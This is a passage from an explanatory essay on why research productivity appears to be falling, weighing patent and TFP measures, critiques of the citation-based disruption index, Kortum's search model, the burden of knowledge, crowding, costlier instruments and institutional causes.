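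The main figures for patents and research spending are the same as in the first version of the paper, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), but the evidence on growth has changed. In 2025 they could estimate the link between patents and growth only for listed companies, and it was roughly stable. In the new version, which covers all patenting companies, the link is positive and, for sales per worker, has become stronger. The new version's main text also omits the 2025 results on the stock-market value of patents.

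### Is a patent a good measure of an idea?

Patent data can show research productivity rising or falling, depending on whether output is measured as the number of new applications or as percentage growth in the stock of patents. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2022) shows this with US figures for 1968 to 2014. New patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year. Dividing applications by the number of patents already in force gives the percentage growth of the stock, which fell by 1.3% a year per researcher, or by 1.6% using effective researchers instead of a head count.

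Fort and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They estimate that more research brings more patents, but warn that the stock of patents need not grow at a faster rate as a result. Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones, who both commented on the work, had defined an idea in 2020 as whatever raises technology by a given percentage. That definition suggests that a patent is not an idea, and that a rising number of patents per researcher is compatible with everything Bloom and Jones reported.

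That answer is incomplete, because patents and TFP give different results even when both are in percentages. Research productivity fell by 1.6% a year measured in patents, far more slowly than the average of about 5% a year measured by TFP between the 1960s and the 2000s. Either the average patent now represents a smaller idea than it did, or ideas of the same size now add less to the economy.

There are good reasons to doubt that patent counts measure invention well. Companies can keep an invention secret, or patent one product many times to keep competitors out. Changes in the law or in how examiners work can also raise the number of patents with no change in what engineers discover. Fort and colleagues allow for such changes by letting the average number of patents differ between five-year periods. This keeps the changes from biasing their estimate of how extra research spending affects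 patenting, but it doesn't correct the simple ratio of patents to research spending, and it makes the period averages hard to interpret. If the state of knowledge had made inventing 20% harder while the patent office had become correspondingly more generous, the averages would not have moved.

Their best reply is that patents have become a better predictor of company growth, when they should have become a worse one if companies were filing more and more worthless patents. This is evidence against a collapse in patent quality, but a company may grow because its patent has taken customers from a competitor, in which case the economy gains less than the company does. As Fort and colleagues noted in 2025, earlier work by Leonid Kogan and others found that a firm's productivity rises with the value of its own patents and falls with the value of its competitors'. Patents can therefore be strongly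 linked to growth within companies but only weakly linked to growth in the economy as a whole.

Patents also miss many ideas. Fort and colleagues raise the possibility that unpatented inventions matter more for growth and have become harder to make, and they cannot rule this out with their data.

### Do markets reward innovators less?

If companies nevertheless invent as well as ever, slower growth needs another explanation, and the essay in *Asterisk* attributes it to the markets in which they sell. A country's productivity is an average of its companies' productivity, weighted by size, so it rises when companies improve and also when more productive companies take business from less productive ones. Economists call the second effect an improvement in allocative efficiency.

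In a hypothetical economy with two companies of equal size, one produces $100,000 per worker and the other $200,000, so the average is $150,000. If both become 10% more productive and stay equal in size, the average also rises 10%. But if the more productive company's share of the workforce also falls from 50% to 40%, the average rises less than 3%, to $154,000. Most of the growth disappears even though neither company has become worse at inventing.

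According to *Asterisk*, Ryan Decker and colleagues found something like this in US census data in 2017. The average company's productivity grew as fast as before, but market share shifted from more productive companies to less productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model of competition between leading and lagging companies to look for the cause. They considered corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market and the speed at which laggards catch up with leaders as possible causes. Slower catching up accounted for nearly all of the decline in business dynamism, which is a broader concept that includes the entry of new companies and the concentration of markets.

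Akcigit and Ates interpret lagging companies' slower catching up as slower diffusion of knowledge. *Asterisk* questions this, because in their model anything that holds laggards back, such as regulation or the power of established companies, would produce the same result. Fort and colleagues also suspect that ideas now spread less easily between companies. They note that companies with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70% of breakthroughs at the start of the period they study, 59% in the 1990s and about 70% at the end. Such companies, they suggest, may be well placed to keep rivals from using what they invent. They also mention a possible measurement problem, since many American companies now design products at home and have them made abroad, while the census records only the sales of their US establishments.

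*Asterisk* cites the stock market as further evidence that inventors earn less. Kogan and colleagues estimate a patent's value from the unusual movement in the company's share price on the day the patent office grants it, and the essay reports that the average patent has lost value by this measure. The 2025 results also show a decline in the patent value associated with extra research. In the late 1970s, 10% more accumulated research spending went with nearly 3% more patent value, but by 2012–2016 it went with no increase. However, the value common to all companies in a given period, after allowing for their research, rose. Investors seem to have valued listed companies' patents more highly in general, while placing less and less value on the additional patents that came from additional research.

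Even a clear fall in value would not show that the inventions were worse, since a share price reflects what the owner expects to earn, not what society gains. *The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) offers one reason the two might diverge. It finds that the effect of research on output rose sharply in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, but competitors' research also became more effective and made each company's inventions obsolete sooner. An invention that earns money for five years instead of ten is worth less to its owner, even if it is just as clever and customers lose nothing by switching to something better.

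Akcigit and Ates argue that laggards rarely catch up, while Ando and colleagues argue that rivals overtake each other's inventions faster than before. These accounts are in tension, but both could be true if competition has become fiercer among leading companies while everyone else falls behind. Fixing a market requires knowing which of these problems it has.

Weak markets also explain too little of the long decline. The study by Fort and colleagues begins in 1977, and research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Even if worsening markets caused all of that fall, a 24-fold fall from the decades before would remain. Nor can weak markets explain the record of computer chips, because the number of transistors on the best available chip does not depend on who buys it in the way that average crop yields depend on who buys better seeds. In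 *Asterisk*'s example, farmers who do not buy better seeds would hold down average yields however good the seeds were.

### Less able researchers and missing equipment

Output per researcher can also fall because the mix of people doing research has changed. Fort and colleagues summarize an argument by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) that people choose between research and other work according to their talents. A small research profession therefore attracts mainly people who are unusually good at research. As the profession expands, it has to recruit people with less of an advantage, so average output falls even if discovery is no harder than before. If 100 researchers each add 0.02 percentage points to growth and another 100 join who are half as good, the average drops to 0.015 percentage points.

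Ekerdt and Wu regard such declines as temporary, since the average settles once the share of people in research stops rising. The recruitment of weaker researchers is a plausible cause, but it probably doesn't explain most of the decline. US research effort rose 23-fold while growth fell by nearly half. Recruiting weaker researchers should not reduce what the strong ones discover, so it cannot explain why growth fell. It could explain the remaining 23-fold drop in research productivity only if the newcomers had contributed nothing. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort also corrects for part of the problem, because a weaker researcher on lower pay counts as less than one effective researcher.

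Many growth models treat researchers as the only input into research, although a modern astronomer also depends on the Very Large Telescope and a geneticist on sequencing machines. Growiec and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research equipment in the United States, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is between 0.7 and 0.8. A value below 1 means that the two are complements, so adding more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other, as when newly hired astronomers all have to wait for the same telescope.

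Growiec and colleagues conclude that a shortage of equipment has held research back and that investment could relieve it. But their own figures show a steeper decline in research productivity once equipment is counted. Between 1968 and 2014, the stock of research equipment and other research capital grew by 3.4% a year, while the number of research workers, defined broadly enough to include dentists, grew by 2.1%. If capital and labour are given equal weight, total research input grew by about 2.7% a year, and the percentage growth of the patent stock per unit of input fell by about 2% a year, compared with 1.3% when only labour is counted.

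Capital grew almost exactly as fast as the number of patent applications, which rose by 3.2% a year, so the amount of equipment per application stayed about the same. That fits the idea that the amount of equipment determines the rate of discovery. But Galileo needed only a small telescope, because some of Jupiter's moons are easy to see. If researchers need ever more elaborate instruments to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate, most people would say that growth through discovery has become harder.

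This objection applies less to Bloom and colleagues' effort measure than to a simple count of scientists, because their measure includes spending on equipment. But it doesn't capture whether laboratories divided their spending well between people and equipment. If they hired too many people and bought too few machines, better spending could have avoided part of the measured decline.

### Nature or institutions

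Which of these explanations is right matters a great deal to rulers who want discovery to slow by itself. A decline caused by the difficulty of the problems would persist under any government, but one caused by badly working markets, restrictive patents or too little equipment would last only until someone fixed the cause.

The best evidence for a natural cause comes from measures that markets can hardly distort. Transistor counts per researcher are the clearest example, at least in percentage terms. Similar declines under very different institutions also suggest a natural cause, and research productivity fell at nearly the same rate in German companies as in the US economy. The evidence would be much stronger if companies got steadily fewer patents or breakthroughs from the same amount of research as knowledge accumulated, while patent law and patenting habits stayed the same. Fort and colleagues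 looked for such a decline and mostly did not find one, though they could not hold patent law constant.

If a country made it easier for new companies to enter markets or for lagging companies to learn from leaders, and growth then rose with no increase in research, that would be evidence that the slowdown had an institutional cause that policy could fix. Such a recovery is most likely to appear in the growth that patents leave unexplained, which has declined since the 1990s. A recovery in output per researcher after a large investment in laboratories would also support Growiec and colleagues. The selection of less able researchers is an intermediate case, because no policy can make everyone equally talented, but the effect ends when the profession stops expanding.

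The answer also affects what to expect from AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, points out that if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint, a large supply of AI researchers is what an economy needs. If the main constraint is in the markets instead, those AI researchers would produce inventions that companies are slow to use.

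On present evidence, the long decline looks mostly natural in the percentage sense, since it began well before the troubles in American markets and appears in fields where those troubles hardly matter. Institutions may well explain much of the more recent weakness in growth. A regime could not safely rely on the institutional part of the brake, because a rival state with better markets, or the regime's own successors, could take up unused inventions without discovering anything new.

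## Are papers and patents becoming less original?

A count of patents gives a new kind of engine the same weight as a new kind of bottle cap, so researchers who study science have looked for ways to measure how far each paper or patent departs from earlier work. The best-known measure is the citation-based disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. When a discovery makes older work obsolete, later authors tend to cite only the discovery, but when it extends older work, they tend to cite both.

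### How the disruption index works

Suppose a paper cites two earlier works, its predecessors. Over the next five years, five papers cite it. Three of them cite neither predecessor, and each of these adds a point. The other two also cite a predecessor, and each of these takes a point away, which leaves one point. Another five papers cite a predecessor but not the paper itself. They add no points, but they do count towards the number of later papers by which one divides the total:

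disruption index = (3 − 2) / (3 + 2 + 5) = 0.1

In general,

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both it and a predecessor, and R the number that cite only a predecessor. The index runs from −1 (everyone who cites the paper or its predecessors cites both) to 1 (everyone cites the paper alone).

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, give some famous examples. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22, because it applied an existing theorem that people went on citing. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a paper with a low score can still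 be important. It can also be surprising. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses that copy their RNA into DNA scores −0.55, although many biologists had thought such copying impossible.

### The reported decline

Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers in the Web of Science database, published between 1945 and 2010, and for 3.9 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2010. The average fell steeply in every field. The table gives the smallest and largest percentage falls for papers and for patents.

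| Field | Average index at the start | Average index in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers: physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0 | 100% |
| Patents: computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents: drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the fall came early, and the figures for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005. Papers in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* declined on the same measure, so large numbers of poor papers in minor journals cannot fully explain the fall.

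However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed roughly level. Their share fell because the total grew much larger. The fields that produced them also changed a good deal over time.

Park and colleagues thought it notable that the decline was so similar across fields, since different fields probably wouldn't run out of easy discoveries at the same rate. But a fault in the records could also affect all fields similarly, and several groups of critics have looked for one. The next table shows how the problems they found would change the made-up paper's score.

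| Situation | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only a predecessor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Database lacks both references | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Database lacks the older reference | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Later authors cite more works | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0.05 |

Gaps in old records make old work look more original than it was, and longer reference lists make recent work look less original than it is. Either effect would produce a decline in measured originality even if actual originality had stayed the same.

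### Missing references

If a database records no references for a paper, later papers can't be counted as citing its predecessors, so a single citation gives it the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the data behind the original study. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from that study's charts of the score distribution, but they still counted in its averages.

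Errors like this can make originality appear to fall sharply. If 30 of every 100 papers in an early year wrongly score 1 and the rest average 0.05, the overall average is about 0.34. If only 2 in 100 wrongly score 1 in a later year and the rest still average 0.05, the overall average drops to about 0.07, even though no paper has become less original.

When Holst and colleagues removed all works with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

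*Nature* published a revised version of the critique in August 2026, under the more cautious title *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, lead researcher Vincent Ginis maintains that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. He adds that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

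Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' data are worse than their own. Holst and colleagues had used SciSciNet, a free database, for much of their work, including the check of 100 papers, because Web of Science is not open to everyone. About a fifth of their sample was editorials, book reviews and other items that rarely cite anything, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 Curious George picture books. Of the 100 papers checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. The original study had left out the other three. The check is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the original data.

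The objection remains, because Holst and colleagues also found that the decline in the Web of Science figures nearly vanished when they removed the papers that score 1. Park and colleagues respond that some landmark papers cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography, so not all such papers should be excluded. They prefer to keep them and control for them with the critics' own regression model, in which a paper's predicted score still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, compares this remaining decline to the difference in score between an ordinary paper and a Nobel laureate's.

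The comparison is roughly right, since those two groups average 0.040 and 0.131, but it exaggerates the decline. The index had originally fallen by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, and 0.082 is less than a quarter of either. The regression also controls for other changes, such as the number of authors, so missing references may not account for all of the difference. Because most papers score close to zero, a small change in the index can move a paper past most of the others.

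### Longer reference lists

Scientists now cite more works per paper than they used to, so more later papers cite any given predecessor. This raises R in the formula and pushes the index towards zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) reanalysed the trend with this problem in mind in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, concluded that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Simulations in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) had already reproduced the size and speed of the observed decline. When the simulated journals capped the length of reference lists, the distribution of scores became much more stable.

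Park and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 2023 and reported that the decline persisted after several adjustments for it. In their reply to Holst and colleagues, they also find a decline in a version of the index that leaves out R. But leaving out R removes only part of the bias, because longer reference lists also raise B. An author who cites 60 works is more likely than one who cites 15 to include both a paper and one of its predecessors.

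Better evidence for a real decline comes from a study by Yu and colleagues, which Park and colleagues cite. It covers 114 million papers in three databases and finds that the decline persists after correcting for both longer reference lists and missing references. Park and colleagues also count nearly 100 studies that report declining disruptiveness, but many use the same index or the same databases and may share the same faults. A few studies report rising disruptiveness in young or fast-moving fields, including AI and fetal surgery, which at least suggests that the index does not fall automatically.

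The average paper has probably become somewhat less disruptive since 1945, but by much less than the original figures suggested, and nobody can say with confidence how much less. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, point out that outsiders could have helped settle the argument if the Web of Science data had been open. By October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise but no full resolution.

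### Patents before 1976

The evidence of a decline is weaker for patents. Park and colleagues' data exclude citations to patents granted before 1976. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, give the example of a 1980 patent that cites 13 patents from between 1958 and 1974. The original study counts it as having no references. For a 2003 patent that cites 11 more recent patents, the data include all 11 references.

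With the older citations restored, the average index for 1980 is 0.09 instead of 0.39. The average for 2010 is 0.05 either way, so the cut-off accounts for 88% of the reported decline. Macher and colleagues found the largest distortion in mechanical patents and the smallest in information technology, probably because inventors in mechanical fields cite older work. They also tried other cut-off years, and each time the index dropped steeply just after the cut-off and then levelled off.

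Park and colleagues still find a fall of 0.155 for patents after they control for those without references. But this control cannot correct the score of a patent that lost only some of its references, like the made-up paper that scores 0.43 without its older reference. Macher and colleagues' figures are therefore more convincing. Macher and colleagues also added citations to published patent applications, which became common after a change in American law in 1999. With these citations included, the average index declines slightly until 2005 and stays about level until 2016.

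### New words and scientists' rankings

One could avoid the problems with citations by looking at the texts instead. Park and colleagues reasoned that disruptive work needs new words, so a decline in disruption should make the language of science less varied. They divided the number of different words in each year's paper titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010, this ratio fell by 76.5% in the social sciences and by 88% in technology. New pairs of words also became rarer as a share of all pairs, and the verbs in titles shifted from ones like "produce" and "determine" to ones like "improve" and "enhance".

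The ratio falls as the number of titles grows, even if each title is as original as before. Ten titles might contain 100 words, 80 of them different. A thousand titles might contain 10,000 words, but perhaps only 3,000 different ones, because common words recur. The ratio would then drop from 0.8 to 0.3. The number of papers grew enormously after 1945, so this effect could explain much of the measured fall.

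In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), Staša Milojević compared equal numbers of physics, astronomy and biomedicine articles from different years. The variety of ideas in their titles grew in some periods but not in others, and these periods of growth did not always match those in the number of papers. This fits the view that more papers don't automatically bring more ideas, but the variety did not steadily decline.

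Studies of patent wording disagree about whether patents are becoming less original. Macher and colleagues found an increase in original patents. They note that Kalyani (2022), who counted new two-word phrases, did not find this increase, whereas Braguinsky and colleagues (2023) found a sharp rise in novel patent applications after 2005. The text-based measure of breakthrough patents that Fort and colleagues used also rose relative to research spending. Each method defines a new idea differently, and the answer seems to depend on which method a researcher uses.

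For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked physicists at leading universities to compare the importance of pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. The physicists tended to rate discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when general relativity and quantum mechanics were developed, above those of later decades. But chemists and medical scientists rated discoveries made after the Second World War slightly higher than earlier ones.

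Database errors can't distort such rankings. But older discoveries have had more time to prove their importance, and physicists learn about quantum mechanics as students, which may make it seem grander than anything recent. The survey also covers only prizewinners, so it measures the quality of the best discoveries but not the number of good ones. If that quality stayed about level while the number of scientists multiplied, the average scientist contributed less to the best work. *Science is getting harder*, a review of several indicators, describes a pattern in science similar to the one Bloom and colleagues found in technology.

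Researchers may soon be able to test automatic measures of originality properly. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes a British competition in which experts read a random sample of recent papers from all disciplines and rated their novelty. The competitors had to predict those ratings without seeing them. However, a measure that works for recent papers might fail for papers from the 1950s, whose records are poorer and whose authors wrote and cited differently.

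### What would a fall in average originality mean for technology?

The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, according to *How AI could slow scientific progress*. When output grows that much, papers can become much less disruptive on average without any drop in the number of breakthroughs. For example, if a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 but still produces 50 highly disruptive ones a year, their share falls from 5% to 0.5%.

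Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern. A much larger research effort yields about the same number of highly disruptive works, which supports the claim that research productivity has declined but not the claim that technological change is slowing down. A government worried about upheavals still has to deal with about as many disruptive inventions each year, however many minor ones appear alongside them. It may even have to deal with more, since Macher and colleagues, using complete citation records, found that the yearly number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially since 2008.

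The index is also a poor guide to how much an invention changes the world. Larry Page's patent for the method that Google used to rank web pages scores only 0.16, and a Monsanto patent on a soybean variety that tolerates weedkiller scores −0.85. Each new generation of computer chips builds on the last, so an index of this kind would probably class most of them as consolidating. Yet better chips have changed economies, armies and police forces far more than most papers that overturned a theory. A regime could therefore face much technological upheaval from work that the index would not class as disruptive.

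A lack of original science might still slow technology later, since decades can pass between a discovery and its use. The clearest warning would be a fall in the absolute number of highly disruptive papers, measured with complete references and adjusted for longer reference lists. Park and colleagues did not find such a fall, even though the index they used probably exaggerates the decline in disruptiveness.

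## Why would discovery get harder as knowledge grows?

Research productivity has fallen, but Bloom and colleagues admit in a VoxEU column that the reason is harder to understand than the trend. The main possible causes are the depletion of easy discoveries, the growing amount that researchers have to learn, crowding, costlier instruments and bad institutions, and several may be at work in the same field. Which causes dominate matters to anyone counting on a natural brake, because AI systems that do research would relieve some but not others.

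### Depletion

People tend to make the easiest discoveries first. According to the VoxEU column, optimists and pessimists about growth both think of discovery as drilling for a fixed quantity of oil, but they disagree about how much is left. Pessimists such as Robert Gordon doubt that anything as life-enhancing as the indoor toilet remains to be discovered. Bloom and colleagues think the cost of extraction matters more than the quantity. Geologists kept forecasting that oil production would peak, and drillers kept finding more oil in deep water and shale, but it cost more to extract.

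Samuel Kortum built the standard model of this process in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). In the model, researchers working on a product draw at random from a pool of possible techniques, some better than others. A draw counts as an invention only if it beats the best technique found so far. Producers always use the best technique, so technology never gets worse, but each invention raises the standard the next draw has to beat.

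One can calculate the chance of success without knowing anything about the pool. After ten draws, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the tenth set a new record is one in ten. For the thousandth draw it is one in a thousand. Adding up these chances (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) gives the number of inventions to expect:

| Draws so far | Chance that the latest draw is an improvement | Expected number of improvements so far |
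|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.8 |

Every tenfold increase in total research brings only about 2.3 more improvements, so research effort has to grow by a steady percentage each year to produce inventions at a constant rate. This fits the pattern Kortum wanted to explain, in which research employment in the United States rose sixfold in four decades while the number of patents a year stayed roughly constant.

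Whether technology keeps advancing also depends on how much better each new invention is. That depends on how quickly techniques become rarer as they get better, which is the shape of the distribution's upper tail.

| Upper tail | Effect of each doubling of total draws | Technology if total draws grow by a steady percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | A smaller and smaller gain | Levels off |
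| Thin (for example, the exponential distribution) | The same absolute gain | Rises in a straight line |
| Thick (the Pareto distribution) | The same percentage gain | Grows by a steady percentage |

Suppose the best technique scores 100 after 1,000 draws and 110 after 2,000. With a thin tail, 4,000 draws would typically bring the score to 120 and 8,000 to 130. With a Pareto tail, the scores would be 121 and 133, and the gap between the two cases would keep widening. In an earlier version of the model, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proved that a constant flow of patents yields steady percentage growth only if the tail is Pareto.

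If the quality of potential techniques has a Pareto tail, Kortum's model becomes the idea production function with a crowding exponent λ of 1, and the difficulty exponent β measures how quickly techniques become rarer as quality rises. Techniques twice as good are rarer by a factor of 2^β, however good the current ones are. The estimated β of about 3 for the US economy would make them one eighth as common. For chips, β is about 0.2, which would make them only 13% less common, so chip designers would have had an exceptionally rich pool to draw from.

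Patent counts no longer support the model as well as they did. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones notes that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the patent office granted 390,000 in all. Jones calculates that economic growth would be about eight times faster if each patent still raised productivity by the same percentage. Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase in patents, but patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before those changes had much effect. Jones concludes that the typical new idea is a small improvement, which suggests a thin tail.

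A deeper objection is that the pool may not stay the same. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, points out that researchers learn from each advance and aim at techniques that nobody would have thought of before. If the worst technique they try improves at the same rate as the best one in use, their chance of success never falls, and a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Jones defends the fixed pool by arguing that discoveries merely come in a certain order. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but the possibility was always there.

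Probably no one can observe the whole pool and settle this, but the long fall in research productivity suggests that learning has not fully made up for depletion. New industries do not seem to have made up for it either. Clancy describes an argument by Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, as when people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. TFP should reflect many of the gains from such leaps, and growth in TFP per researcher has fallen too. Still, the VoxEU column allows that researchers may just have reached a hard stretch that will soon end.

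### The burden of knowledge

Newton's successors had to learn Newton's physics before they could improve on it, and their own successors had to learn more. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calls this the burden of knowledge. Young researchers can respond by studying longer, which shortens their careers, or by mastering a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues who know the rest.

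In a 2009 article on American inventors, he found both responses in patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Per decade, the age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the average team grew by about 17%, and the chance that an inventor's next patent would be in a different field fell by about 6%. Teams were also larger, and inventors more specialised, in fields where each patent rested on a longer chain of earlier ones. This last comparison is the best evidence for the mechanism, because a general trend towards teamwork would not explain why teams were larger in those fields.

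The pattern also holds for the most successful researchers. Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major work about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. Benjamin Jones (2010) found in *Age and Great Invention* that they did not make up for the late start by producing more after early middle age. If a productive career used to run from 25 to 55, an eight-year delay removes more than a quarter of it.

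However, a late start does little to explain the fall in measured research productivity. Measures of research effort mostly exclude students who have not begun research, so longer training reduces the number of researchers more than the output of each. It lowers output per researcher only if the lost years would have been more productive than average, which is possible if people are most inventive when young.

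Larger teams directly reduce output per inventor, because more people share the credit for each invention. If teams had grown by 17% in each of the eight decades since the 1930s and the value of an invention had not changed, output per inventor would have fallen by a factor of about 3.5. That would still leave a factor of nearly 12 unexplained in the 41-fold decline in research productivity across the US economy.

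The same trends also have other explanations. Young scientists may train for longer because they are waiting for scarce jobs, and teams may grow because a large instrument needs a large crew. Specialists can be more productive than generalists, as in any division of labour. Some discoveries also reduce the amount scientists need to learn, since a good theory can replace a great deal of older learning, as when astronomers no longer had to master Ptolemy's epicycles.

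### Crowding

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed designs for a telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If either man had worked on something else, the telephone would still have arrived at about the same time. Such duplication becomes more common as more people work on the same problems.

The crowding exponent λ measures the loss. If λ is 0.5, the 23-fold increase in American research effort since the 1930s would by itself have cut research productivity by a factor of about 4.8, the square root of 23. The rest of the 41-fold fall, a factor of about 8.5, would need another explanation. But nobody knows λ well enough to say how much of the fall crowding caused.

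Crowding can also make papers compete for attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that readers faced with too many papers would judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and so overlook ideas that did not fit. They also expected new ideas to interfere with each other, and compared this to sand falling on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small avalanches get in each other's way and none spreads far.

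The citation data fit these expectations. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changes considerably from year to year, with a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

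New papers that reached the top of a large field also got there faster. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so, as more people gradually came across it. In the largest fields, it typically took less than a year. A good idea that needs time to win people over seems to have little chance in the largest fields.

Fields also get larger as they get older, so the stable ranking could instead be a sign of success. As Chu and Evans explain in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, a new field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, then grow because it has a good canon. They find that size still matters after allowing for the passage of time, but accept that they cannot rule out other causes.

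Their results also concern scientists' attention, which may matter less for technology. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the study's hypothesis "sadly" very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily test. The gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning both spread quickly through crowded fields because anyone could see that they worked. Inventions that work are the ones a regime has most reason to fear, and they are also the least likely to go unnoticed in a crowded field.

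Clancy reports that Staša Milojević more recently extended her analysis of paper titles to all of science from 1900 to 2020. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct phrases grew at varying rates until about 2005, then began what appears to be its longest decline on record, even as the number of papers kept rising. More scientists seem to be crowding into the same ideas, though the same decline would be expected if they were running out of new ones.

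### Costlier instruments

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1996) compares science to exploration outwards from home. The territory consists of physical conditions such as temperature, pressure and the energy of particles. Human senses evolved for everyday conditions, so early scientists could study nearby phenomena with their eyes and hands. Their successors needed apparatus to reach more extreme conditions.

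Each generation of apparatus lets scientists study a new range of phenomena. Once they have made the major discoveries there, they find little more, which Rescher calls discovery saturation. The next generation has to be roughly ten times better at measuring, magnifying, heating or cooling, and it costs more. Repeating old experiments on old equipment produces no discoveries, because only the first person to find something has discovered it. For example, an early device for measuring the radioactivity of gases began in research laboratories, reached graduate classes in the mid-1930s and eventually became a cheap product for high schools, long after researchers had stopped using it.

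Rescher's account of the pool of possible discoveries is almost the opposite of Kortum's. He thinks that science has no natural end and that new phenomena are as plentiful far from what we have already explored as they are close to it. In his view, discovery slows only because reaching new phenomena gets more expensive, especially near barriers such as absolute zero or the speed of light, where he expects each further step to be exponentially harder than the last.

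He supports the argument with examples from physics, the field that suits it best, rather than with a measured relation between cost and discovery. Mathematicians and programmers don't need particle accelerators, and some instruments, such as gene sequencers, have become both better and much cheaper. Exotic phenomena may also have few uses. If particles that exist only at enormous energies never lead to a product, the cost of finding them is a poor guide to the cost of improving technology.

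### Institutions

The last group of causes comes from companies, regulators and markets rather than from knowledge itself. Companies do some research defensively, for example to patent every variation of a product before a competitor can. This costs as much as other research but adds little to technology. Regulators may also become more cautious. In their 2012 article on drug research, Scannell and colleagues argued that regulators tighten the rules after each scandal and seldom relax them when nothing goes wrong. Measured growth would also slow if markets rewarded innovators less.

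Clancy lists other possible explanations from recent research. Ashish Arora and colleagues study companies' retreat from basic science. Haochuan Cui and colleagues look at the ageing of the scientific workforce. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argue that judging scientists by citations discourages them from exploring new ideas that few others work on yet. Clancy does not choose between such causes and a limit set by nature.

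Bad institutions are easy to find, but they don't easily explain the size of the decline. If scientists spend half their time on grant applications and compliance, abolishing that work would at most double their output. To explain a 41-fold fall, institutions would have had to get 5% worse every year for eight decades, in industries as different as farming and chip making. They more plausibly explain why certain fields, such as drug development, have done particularly badly.

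### Recombination

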